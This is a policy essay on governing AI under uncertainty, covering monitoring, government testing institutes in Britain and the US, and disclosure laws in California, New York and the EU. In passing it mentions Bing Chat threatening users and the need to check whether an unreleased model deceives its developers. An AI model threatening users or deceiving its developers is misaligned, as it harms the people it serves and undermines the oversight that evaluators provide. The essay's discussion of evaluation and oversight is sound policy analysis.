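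The example therefore doesn't settle what a government should do about AI. It shows that people can agree on monitoring while disagreeing about the probability of failure, as long as the monitoring works reasonably well and they don't consider the loss too large to risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, and to count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. They point out that researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover.

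### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage nobody can predict its effects well. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

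Governments can err by regulating too early or by preparing too late. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes how America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, only for the personal computer to make it mostly obsolete almost immediately. It also describes how the International Energy Agency kept predicting for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. A government that relied on those forecasts would have prepared too late.

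Winter and Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate well later. This is like buying a financial option, where the buyer pays a small sum now for the right, but not the duty, to do something later. An option is worth most when the future is very uncertain and the buyer could not get the same right quickly in an emergency. Winter and Bullock think both conditions apply to government capacity. Recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and writing suitable legal powers takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

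Winter and Bullock argue that this would cost companies very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department once every few months. The government would bear most of the costs, and Winter and Bullock think it should spend almost without limit. They say a programme would easily be worth funding even if there were a 95% chance that the money was wasted.

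That conclusion depends on an assumption that many sceptics reject. Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone who expects slow change over several decades might still want the option, but only if it didn't cost too much. An agency with broad, flexible powers might also use them badly. Winter and Bullock agree that this concern is reasonable and suggest narrower powers and oversight by Congress and the White House.

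Modest measures can also appeal to people who want much stricter rules at once. California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers publish their safety policies, while a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of being adopted soon. People who want the treaty can support the modest measures and keep campaigning for it. The worried observer in the worked example votes for monitoring for this reason when the permanent precaution is not available. The reason no longer holds if politicians then treat monitoring as a substitute for the precaution.

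The think tank RAND has published a related argument about national security. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They say their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

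All these proposals deal better with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's problems are hard to foresee early on, than with the second, that the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. Expert staff and disclosure rules let a government learn about problems sooner, but they don't stop hospitals, banks and armies from coming to depend on AI. Officials might know exactly what is wrong with a system and still be unable to switch it off because too much depends on it.

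### Harms that do not depend on the forecast

Many of the harms that worry sceptics have nothing to do with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include discrimination, sudden job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They think these harms matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology, because such harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests.

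Sceptics also have reason to worry about deliberate attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument for gradual change does not cover misuse. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can attack it without waiting for that. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, which often cannot defend themselves. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the buyer had used AI. Someone who fears that an engineered virus could end civilisation would want the same screening.

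Such overlaps can persuade people who are not convinced by the argument about catastrophe. In the worked example, a stronger sceptic who put the chance of failure at 0.1% would lose about 0.10 by paying for monitoring. But if the monitoring also prevented ordinary harms worth more than 0.10, this sceptic would gain from it.

But an institution that is good at finding one kind of harm may be poor at finding another. An inspector checking whether a model discriminates against tenants needs records from the landlords who use it. Checking whether an unreleased model is deceiving its developers requires access inside the company and staff who can keep its secrets. A ministry could set up an office that did only the first job and tell both camps that it had met their demands. The two jobs also compete for funding, as the 2025 Paris summit showed.

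### Agreement without a shared theory

So far the two camps have had different reasons for the same policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), and thought it was how courts function. Judges who disagree deeply about justice can agree on who should win a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling that disagreement. People outside the courts can also support a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without much of a theory of punishment. They can agree to protect endangered species, some because they feel a duty to nature, others because they value stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

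Sunstein contrasted this with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs share abstract principles of justice. Sunstein was more interested in people who can agree on a particular case even though they cannot agree on the principles. He thought such agreements also show respect, because nobody has to attack another person's deepest commitments to get something done.

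He also described the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. They may all favour racial equality, for example, but argue about affirmative action. Legislators do something similar when they tell an agency to make "reasonable" rules and leave officials to decide what is reasonable. Much of the agreement in the surveys of AI experts, such as the support for pausing if AI becomes dangerous, is of this kind.

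*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. At the time, researchers who studied present harms, such as biased software, often worked apart from those who studied the long-term risks of advanced AI. The paper recommends such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the dispute looks unlikely to end soon. The subjects it suggests include military AI, disinformation and rules for publishing research that others could misuse.

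The paper also gives three warnings. Because the parties have not examined their differences, they may not know in advance which new development will end the agreement. They may also compromise too early, when further argument would have led both sides to a better policy. And if they agree only on vague values such as "responsible AI development", they have stopped debating their principles and still have no policy. To avoid this vagueness, the paper recommends agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

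*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis but holds that their policy conclusions may be correct, precisely because AI is not normal. On this view, the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks, and must keep control of the technology's direction. Both sides can therefore support the same spending on cyber defence, but they might well disagree about whether a defensive tool should be available to everyone.

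### Testing measures against several futures

Some analysts look for robust measures, meaning measures worth taking under several competing forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has done this for Europe in *AI Preparedness*, which uses five scenarios: AI progress slows down ("Plateau"); a few companies dominate ("Big AI"); the United States and China compete ("Arms Race"); countries cooperate after a serious incident or convincing evidence of catastrophic risk ("Diplomacy"); and AI systems fully automate their own research and development ("Takeoff").

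CFG began with more than 40 policies. Its evaluators rated each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending each policy and which ten they would choose. CFG kept 20 policies that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and choices. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a significant danger in it under some scenario.

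Both camps would welcome several of the results. CFG wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because every other recommendation depends on people who understand the technology. It also wants more safety research and AI-based cyber defences for critical infrastructure. Other proposals are much less neutral, such as special zones for building data centres and a "CERN for AI", a joint European institution that would train its own advanced models. They did well partly because CFG was asking what would strengthen Europe's position. Someone whose main fear is "Takeoff" might think that another institution training frontier models would make things worse.

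A robust policy may also be much more useful in one future than in another. CFG's first recommendation, a unified European capital market, is critical in "Big AI" and "Arms Race" but less urgent in "Plateau". CFG rates it as very difficult and politically hard to achieve. CFG also says governments should not pick individual policies from the list, because many depend on each other. This weakens the case for calling them robust, because adopting 20 interdependent policies is a large commitment, whereas a government can adopt one policy that works in every future and lose little if the rest fail.

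In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (RAND, March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues look for shared conditions instead of shared policies. They argue that people need two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with it in which they keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. People who want to build AI quickly and people who want to stop could both accept these aims, but they would still disagree about whether the world is more stable if America develops AI faster or slower. Predd and colleagues hope to turn a polarised debate towards concrete strategies, where most of the disagreement is likely to return.

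### Late warnings and measures that backfire

Monitoring works only if the warning leaves enough time to act. In the worked example, the precaution prevents 80% of the loss even when people wait for an alarm. If it prevented less than about 45% because the alarm came late, the sceptic would do better without monitoring. The alarmed camp expects very late warnings, as in *AI 2027*, where officials start to plan only a month before Agent-4 appears. A sceptic who expects change to take decades has less reason to worry about late warnings. The two camps may therefore value the same monitoring body very differently, even if they agree on how many dangers it would detect.

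Some warnings already arrive late. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported under the European law. It mentions two incidents that became known only later: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. A long period without a disaster can also mislead people. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that the space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded on the tenth launch, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

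The reasoning also fails for measures that help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor think transparency helps in any future, so neither camp has to compromise on it. But limiting the number of organisations that can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, while giving a few companies too much power if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Making AI widely available has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't count measures such as promoting open models and competition between regulators among their "no regret" policies. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

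Even when gathering evidence, a government may have to choose which kind to prioritize. Narayanan and Kapoor note that outside researchers can study risks more easily when a model is open, but that it is easier to monitor how people use a model when its developer keeps control of it.

### Waiting for evidence

The hardest case is when people use the search for evidence as a reason to do nothing. Casper and colleagues argue that this has happened before and could happen with AI. They quote three similar-sounding calls for more evidence before the government acts. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill. The similarity shows that the argument is old and that industries have abused it, but the members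 of Congress may still have been right about the bill.

Their stronger point is that if governments wait for evidence that only companies have, the companies can decide how long the wait lasts. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the field's conference a leading role in judging the science, but Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023.

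Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 such measures for AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

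The people whom Casper and colleagues criticise can reasonably reply that they hold similar views, and the two sides have little left to dispute about process rules. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, among them Narayanan, wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which is close to what Casper and colleagues say about bans. Casper and colleagues still object that the 2024 article's recommendations were too vague to act on and that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. But two months after Casper and colleagues' paper, Narayanan and Kapoor called for "evidence-seeking policies" and said that these might require regulation. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask for stronger justification when a government restricts people who have not caused the harm, on the basis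 of dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Opponents might still say that the 15 measures are a burden or will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding measures on the list, and that if the information later leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found it persuasive. This is a good answer for a reporting duty. It is less convincing for an outside assessment that a company must pass before releasing a model, because such an assessment can work as a ban even though it is formally a process rule.

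They are also rather relaxed about which companies must report, and defend thresholds based on computing power or cost because the worst result they foresee is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. But a threshold can also miss models that matter. The California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a covered model, whereas a legislature would have to pass another law to change it.

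None of this guarantees that anyone will act on the evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, where the two camps agree. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, which they say would be when transformative AI is "imminent" and the dangers are becoming visible. But a sceptic and a worried observer could disagree about whether that point had come, even given the same test results.

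## Building expertise inside government and keeping it

A government that employs no AI experts has to rely on what companies and private testing firms tell it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators, but their companies can restrict the evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* pointed out in November 2026. Even a good outside report is of limited use if nobody in government can tell what the testers left out.

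### What it takes to judge a model

Testing an AI agent is slow, skilled work. Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was right, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators have to go through every step to find such mistakes, and they still have no standard procedure for doing so. A government therefore needs researchers who can invent tests as well as officials who can run existing ones.

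AI companies compete with governments for the same researchers. In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is a lot for the British civil service but much less than leading AI companies pay. Some people accept the lower pay because a government can offer work that no company can, such as comparing unreleased models from rival developers. A budget can also cover fewer experts than people expect. If each expert cost $300,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 33 people for a year and leave almost nothing for computing power.

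Evaluators need that computing power because an agent may work on a single task for hours and they have to repeat each task many times. A model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. They can run some tests on the developer's computers, but the developer may then be able to see what they are testing. In a Project Syndicate commentary that the Slovenian newspaper Delo published in autumn 2026, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin say they think the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September leaves most safety testing to the companies. The accord also leaves open whether any American public body should have enough computing power to run its own tests.

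Some evaluators also need security clearances. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator has to know what works, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The clearance process can take months and may exclude foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI research workforce.

Evaluators also need to see a model before its release day if they are to influence the decision to release it. American developers began sharing details of their models voluntarily under President Biden. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order intended to give the government more information about models' capabilities before their release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Neither arrangement gives the government a general legal power of inspection.

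Finally, evaluators must be free to report findings that their own government or a powerful company would rather not hear. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests by crashing them into walls with dummies inside. The agency sets national standards and shares its test data with the public, so carmakers cannot keep bad results from buyers.

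### Keeping knowledge when people leave

If a quarter of a 40-person team left each year, only about 17 of the original members would remain after three years. Governments cannot prevent this when companies pay so much more. Some turnover is also useful, because people who come from companies and universities bring current knowledge. But a government can organise the work so that a team still knows how to do it after its members change.

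The simplest way to keep expertise is to write down the test methods in enough detail for a stranger to repeat them. A useful record covers the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring and the reasons for discarding any results. Suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous biology only because its developer has trained it to refuse such questions. An experienced evaluator would ask for a version without that training, to find out how well the model can answer them. A successor who didn't know why this matters might test the ordinary version and report that the model was harmless.

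Shared software also preserves some of this knowledge. AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, for free in 2024, so a new employee may have used it before joining, and the tool would still exist if the institute closed. Governments have begun to develop methods together too. The international network of AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise in testing agents in 2025 and published points of agreement on automated tests in February 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). If one country loses its experts in a shared method, it can relearn the method from the others.

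If an institute keeps case records of its test results and what later happened with each model, new staff can see which tests predicted problems and which missed them. Much of this material belongs to companies, so the institute needs a secure archive and clear rules about who may read it.

Secondments, in which a company or university lends an employee for a year or two, bring in recent experience quickly. But they create conflicts of interest, since an employee on loan from a developer may be testing a future employer's model or a competitor's. The government also loses the employee's knowledge when the loan ends, unless permanent staff have worked alongside them. Permanent staff are more likely to stay if they can be promoted as researchers without becoming managers.

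Knowledge about testing AI also goes out of date much faster than an airline's knowledge about accidents. METR's time-horizon tasks, for example, are already too easy to measure the best models well. Even a perfect record of an obsolete test is of little use, so an institute needs people who can design new tests as well as people who can repeat existing ones.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

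AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, grew out of a task force that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at nearly $90 million, while the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre implies about $80 million. In 2025 the institute gave a figure of £66 million a year, which is close to Lee and Hedlin's, and said it had more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

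The institute tests frontier models, studies the risks and possible safeguards, and advises ministers. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would focus on security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which leaves out much of what worries the sceptics.

Besides Inspect, AISI has published a December 2025 report on trends in its tests of frontier models and the May 2026 estimate of how fast METR's time horizon is growing. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of their joint test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before the model's release. Outside researchers can check and criticise such work, but they often cannot see whether it changed what a minister or a company did.

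The institute's main weakness is that it depends on foreign companies. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index that Lee and Hedlin quote. AISI can study the most important models before release only if their American owners agree. That gives it a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

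### The American centre

The United States has the opposite problem. It has most of the leading developers but a very small testing body. That body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It took that name after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026.

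The centre lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and other staff had also left.

The centre has also stopped publishing its findings about the safety of AI systems. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why such reports had suddenly stopped. The Associated Press's account does not give a reason. The centre may still be testing models in secret, since Reuters said in October that it had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. But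 the public and most outside researchers can no longer judge that work.

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) supports the lower figure, reporting that Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre may have received less than that. Lee and Hedlin do not explain their figure, which might include money from another source or refer to another year. Britain spends several times as much as either figure.

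A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre by statute. It now exists only by executive decision, which makes it easier to rename, shrink or close. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, before the centre's latest change of name. The bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate legislation.

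Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget, because a centre with plenty of money but too few expert posts would have to spend the remaining money on contractors, who take much of what they learn with them when they leave.

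The committee's caution is understandable, since there are few precedents for such a body. But uncertainty about the centre's future makes recruitment harder, because researchers deciding whether to leave well-paid jobs want to know that it will exist in three years. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company might need a competent tester, prefer one federal body to many state regulators, or both.

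### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information via Reuters. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press wrote that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials, so the details of the arrangement are uncertain.

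Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence. White House staff might delay or soften a finding that embarrassed the president or an allied company, and under an informal arrangement, outsiders have no written rules to check the staff's actions against. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

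Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. A small unit inside a standards agency has little power to make the Pentagon or the intelligence services listen, and the White House has much more. If testers find a dangerous flaw a week before a release, they need to quickly reach someone who can call the company's chief executive. Telling the president about a finding in private could also change a decision that a published report would not.

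The dates are consistent with political interference, and also with an administration trying to rescue a badly run office. The reports had stopped by August, before the planned move became public in October, so the move cannot have caused the halt. But The Information also reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. White House involvement may therefore have begun before the reports stopped, and in roughly the same month as the first director's dismissal.

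The promised influence has proved fragile. Cairncross lost his job in November, and a person familiar with the decision said that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials to do the job effectively. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will succeed him. She has run cybersecurity at large companies, so she may understand the testers' work better than he did, but they will have to build a new relationship with her. No source has yet reported a larger budget.

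On 4 October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's testers work. Kupor could still help the testers, because his office oversees federal hiring.

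The force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. By late November Stephen Miller had become chief of staff. Lee and Hedlin say the force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of hacking and other incidents, but they stress that it is not a regulator.

On 3 December administration officials met the companies that had signed the September accord, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) links this meeting to the force. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at the meeting to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. In November, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had asked what role government testing plays if companies test themselves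 or hire others to do it. Government experts could check the auditors' work, but the White House has not said how it will monitor the accord.

### Authority and expertise in Europe and China

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act, and said in 2025 that the office employed more than 125 people. That total includes lawyers, policy staff and people who promote the use of AI, so it is a poor guide to how many can test a frontier model. The office has legal powers over developers that AISI lacks, but it needs the same scarce researchers to use them well.

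Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, judged that European institutions had little ability to monitor progress in frontier AI. They also found that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that few of the world's leading AI researchers work there, so a European body has to recruit from a small local pool or attract people from abroad. The researchers, from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations among others, recommend that the Commission's president first order a full report on Europe's preparedness for AGI. This would take longer but give the EU a better plan.

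China's government has plenty of authority, but Lee and Hedlin argue that it is poorly connected to experts. China has no central body for AI safety. The internet regulator, the planning commission and at least two ministries supervise AI companies, and some agencies lack the technical ability to assess frontier models. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records. Officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, but Lee and Hedlin think the government will eventually need its own testing teams with enough computing power.

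### A survey of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, tried to measure such differences in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind its report. The report assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil, on 22 indicators in six areas. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute, and then placed it in one of five tiers on each indicator.

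The report counts the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". The percentages below are shares of all the ratings in an area, so 51% does not mean that 51% of countries are well prepared.

| Area | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Dedicated bodies, funding and oversight of government's own AI use (7) |
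| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by developers (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
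| Accountability and supply chains | 27% | Permissions and traceability for agents (about a third) | Governance of data, suppliers and open-source AI (5) |

Countries have found it easier to write standards and join international bodies than to do work that needs specialists. Fewer than 40% have stable arrangements for adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail, and safety audits. The report links uneven progress on testing and audits to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. High-income countries did better overall, but the poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to represent poorer countries.

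The researchers read public documents, and they acknowledge that governments differ in how much they publish. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a country with a capable but secret testing team could look worse than one that publishes more. They sensibly do not publish an overall ranking. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, so readers may reasonably want an independent team to repeat the assessment.

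The questions also miss some differences between AISI and CAISSI. Each counts as a national safety institute, although one has about eight times the other's budget. A country gets credit on the safety research indicator for any official safety report since January 2024, so it would keep that credit if its institute stopped publishing in 2026. The World Internet Conference designed the survey to show which arrangements exist, and the survey is much less useful for showing whether they are getting stronger or weaker.

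### From a budget to usable capacity

Some of the survey's criteria point to a better measure. The researchers do not treat a written rule as proof that anyone follows it, and for several indicators they look for records of enforcement, exercises or responses to real incidents. To reach the top tier for organisation and resources, a country must have a dedicated body, public funding and a published inspection of the government's own use or governance of AI, with evidence that officials acted on the recommendations.

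A similar approach would work for a testing institute. The most useful evidence would be a case where its findings changed a decision, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Such cases may be rare if most models are safe enough to release, so an institute should also record what it would have advised if the results had been worse.

An institute can check whether it has kept its knowledge by asking a new employee to repeat an old test from the written record. If the result is similar, the knowledge no longer depends on the person who designed the test. The institute should also measure how long it takes to assess a new model, and whether it receives the strongest version or, like the evaluators in *AI 2027*, a weaker one. A larger budget does not necessarily improve any of these.

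Independence is harder to measure, because an institute that never publishes an unwelcome finding may have been silenced or may have had none to report. Publishing methods and results on a fixed schedule, with secret details removed, would help outsiders tell the difference. At the December meeting, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but outsiders would need to see the analysis to judge it.

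Congress can ask for evidence the public cannot see, including secret test results and staff records. Democrats, who take control in January 2027, have already complained that the administration was slow to explain recent outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, which followed repairs to software flaws that AI had found. Explaining such a failure quickly, while companies are still giving incomplete accounts, would be a hard test of the government's own experts.

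## Disclosure, testing and outside inspection of AI developers

Government experts can judge only what they see, and most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. The public sees some of it in documents the law requires. Officials receive more in confidence, and outside testers see other parts under agreements they negotiate with the developer. The developer decides much of what each group sees.

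### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains. These large developers must publish a framework on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

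According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must describe the company's governance, safeguards and cybersecurity, and assess the risks of models the company uses internally. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

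The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company writes the framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments, such as a promise to "consider" outside testing, which is almost impossible to break.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see this as one of the main decisions California still faces. The state has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. The report takes its title from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Newsom set up after he vetoed an earlier bill. Under a "trust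 but verify" approach, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the claims.

SB 53's provisions for checking developers are weaker than its disclosure requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no robust requirement for third-party verification, so the state may be able to enforce it only in egregious cases. The group quotes the California experts, who wrote that transparency alone is insufficient because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside assessment and prepare for recursive self-improvement, but they defend starting with disclosure because it produces evidence for later laws. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California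 Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) reported that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which would give the state some expertise of its own.

New York and Illinois have followed California. Illinois has a similar framework in SB 315. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act resembles California's SB 53 but creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows higher fines for repeat violations.

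Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, also commits developers of the most powerful models to independent outside evaluation. Developers can skip this evaluation if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

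| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million | None |
| Outside testing | Developer describes any use of it | Developer describes any use of it | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
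| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

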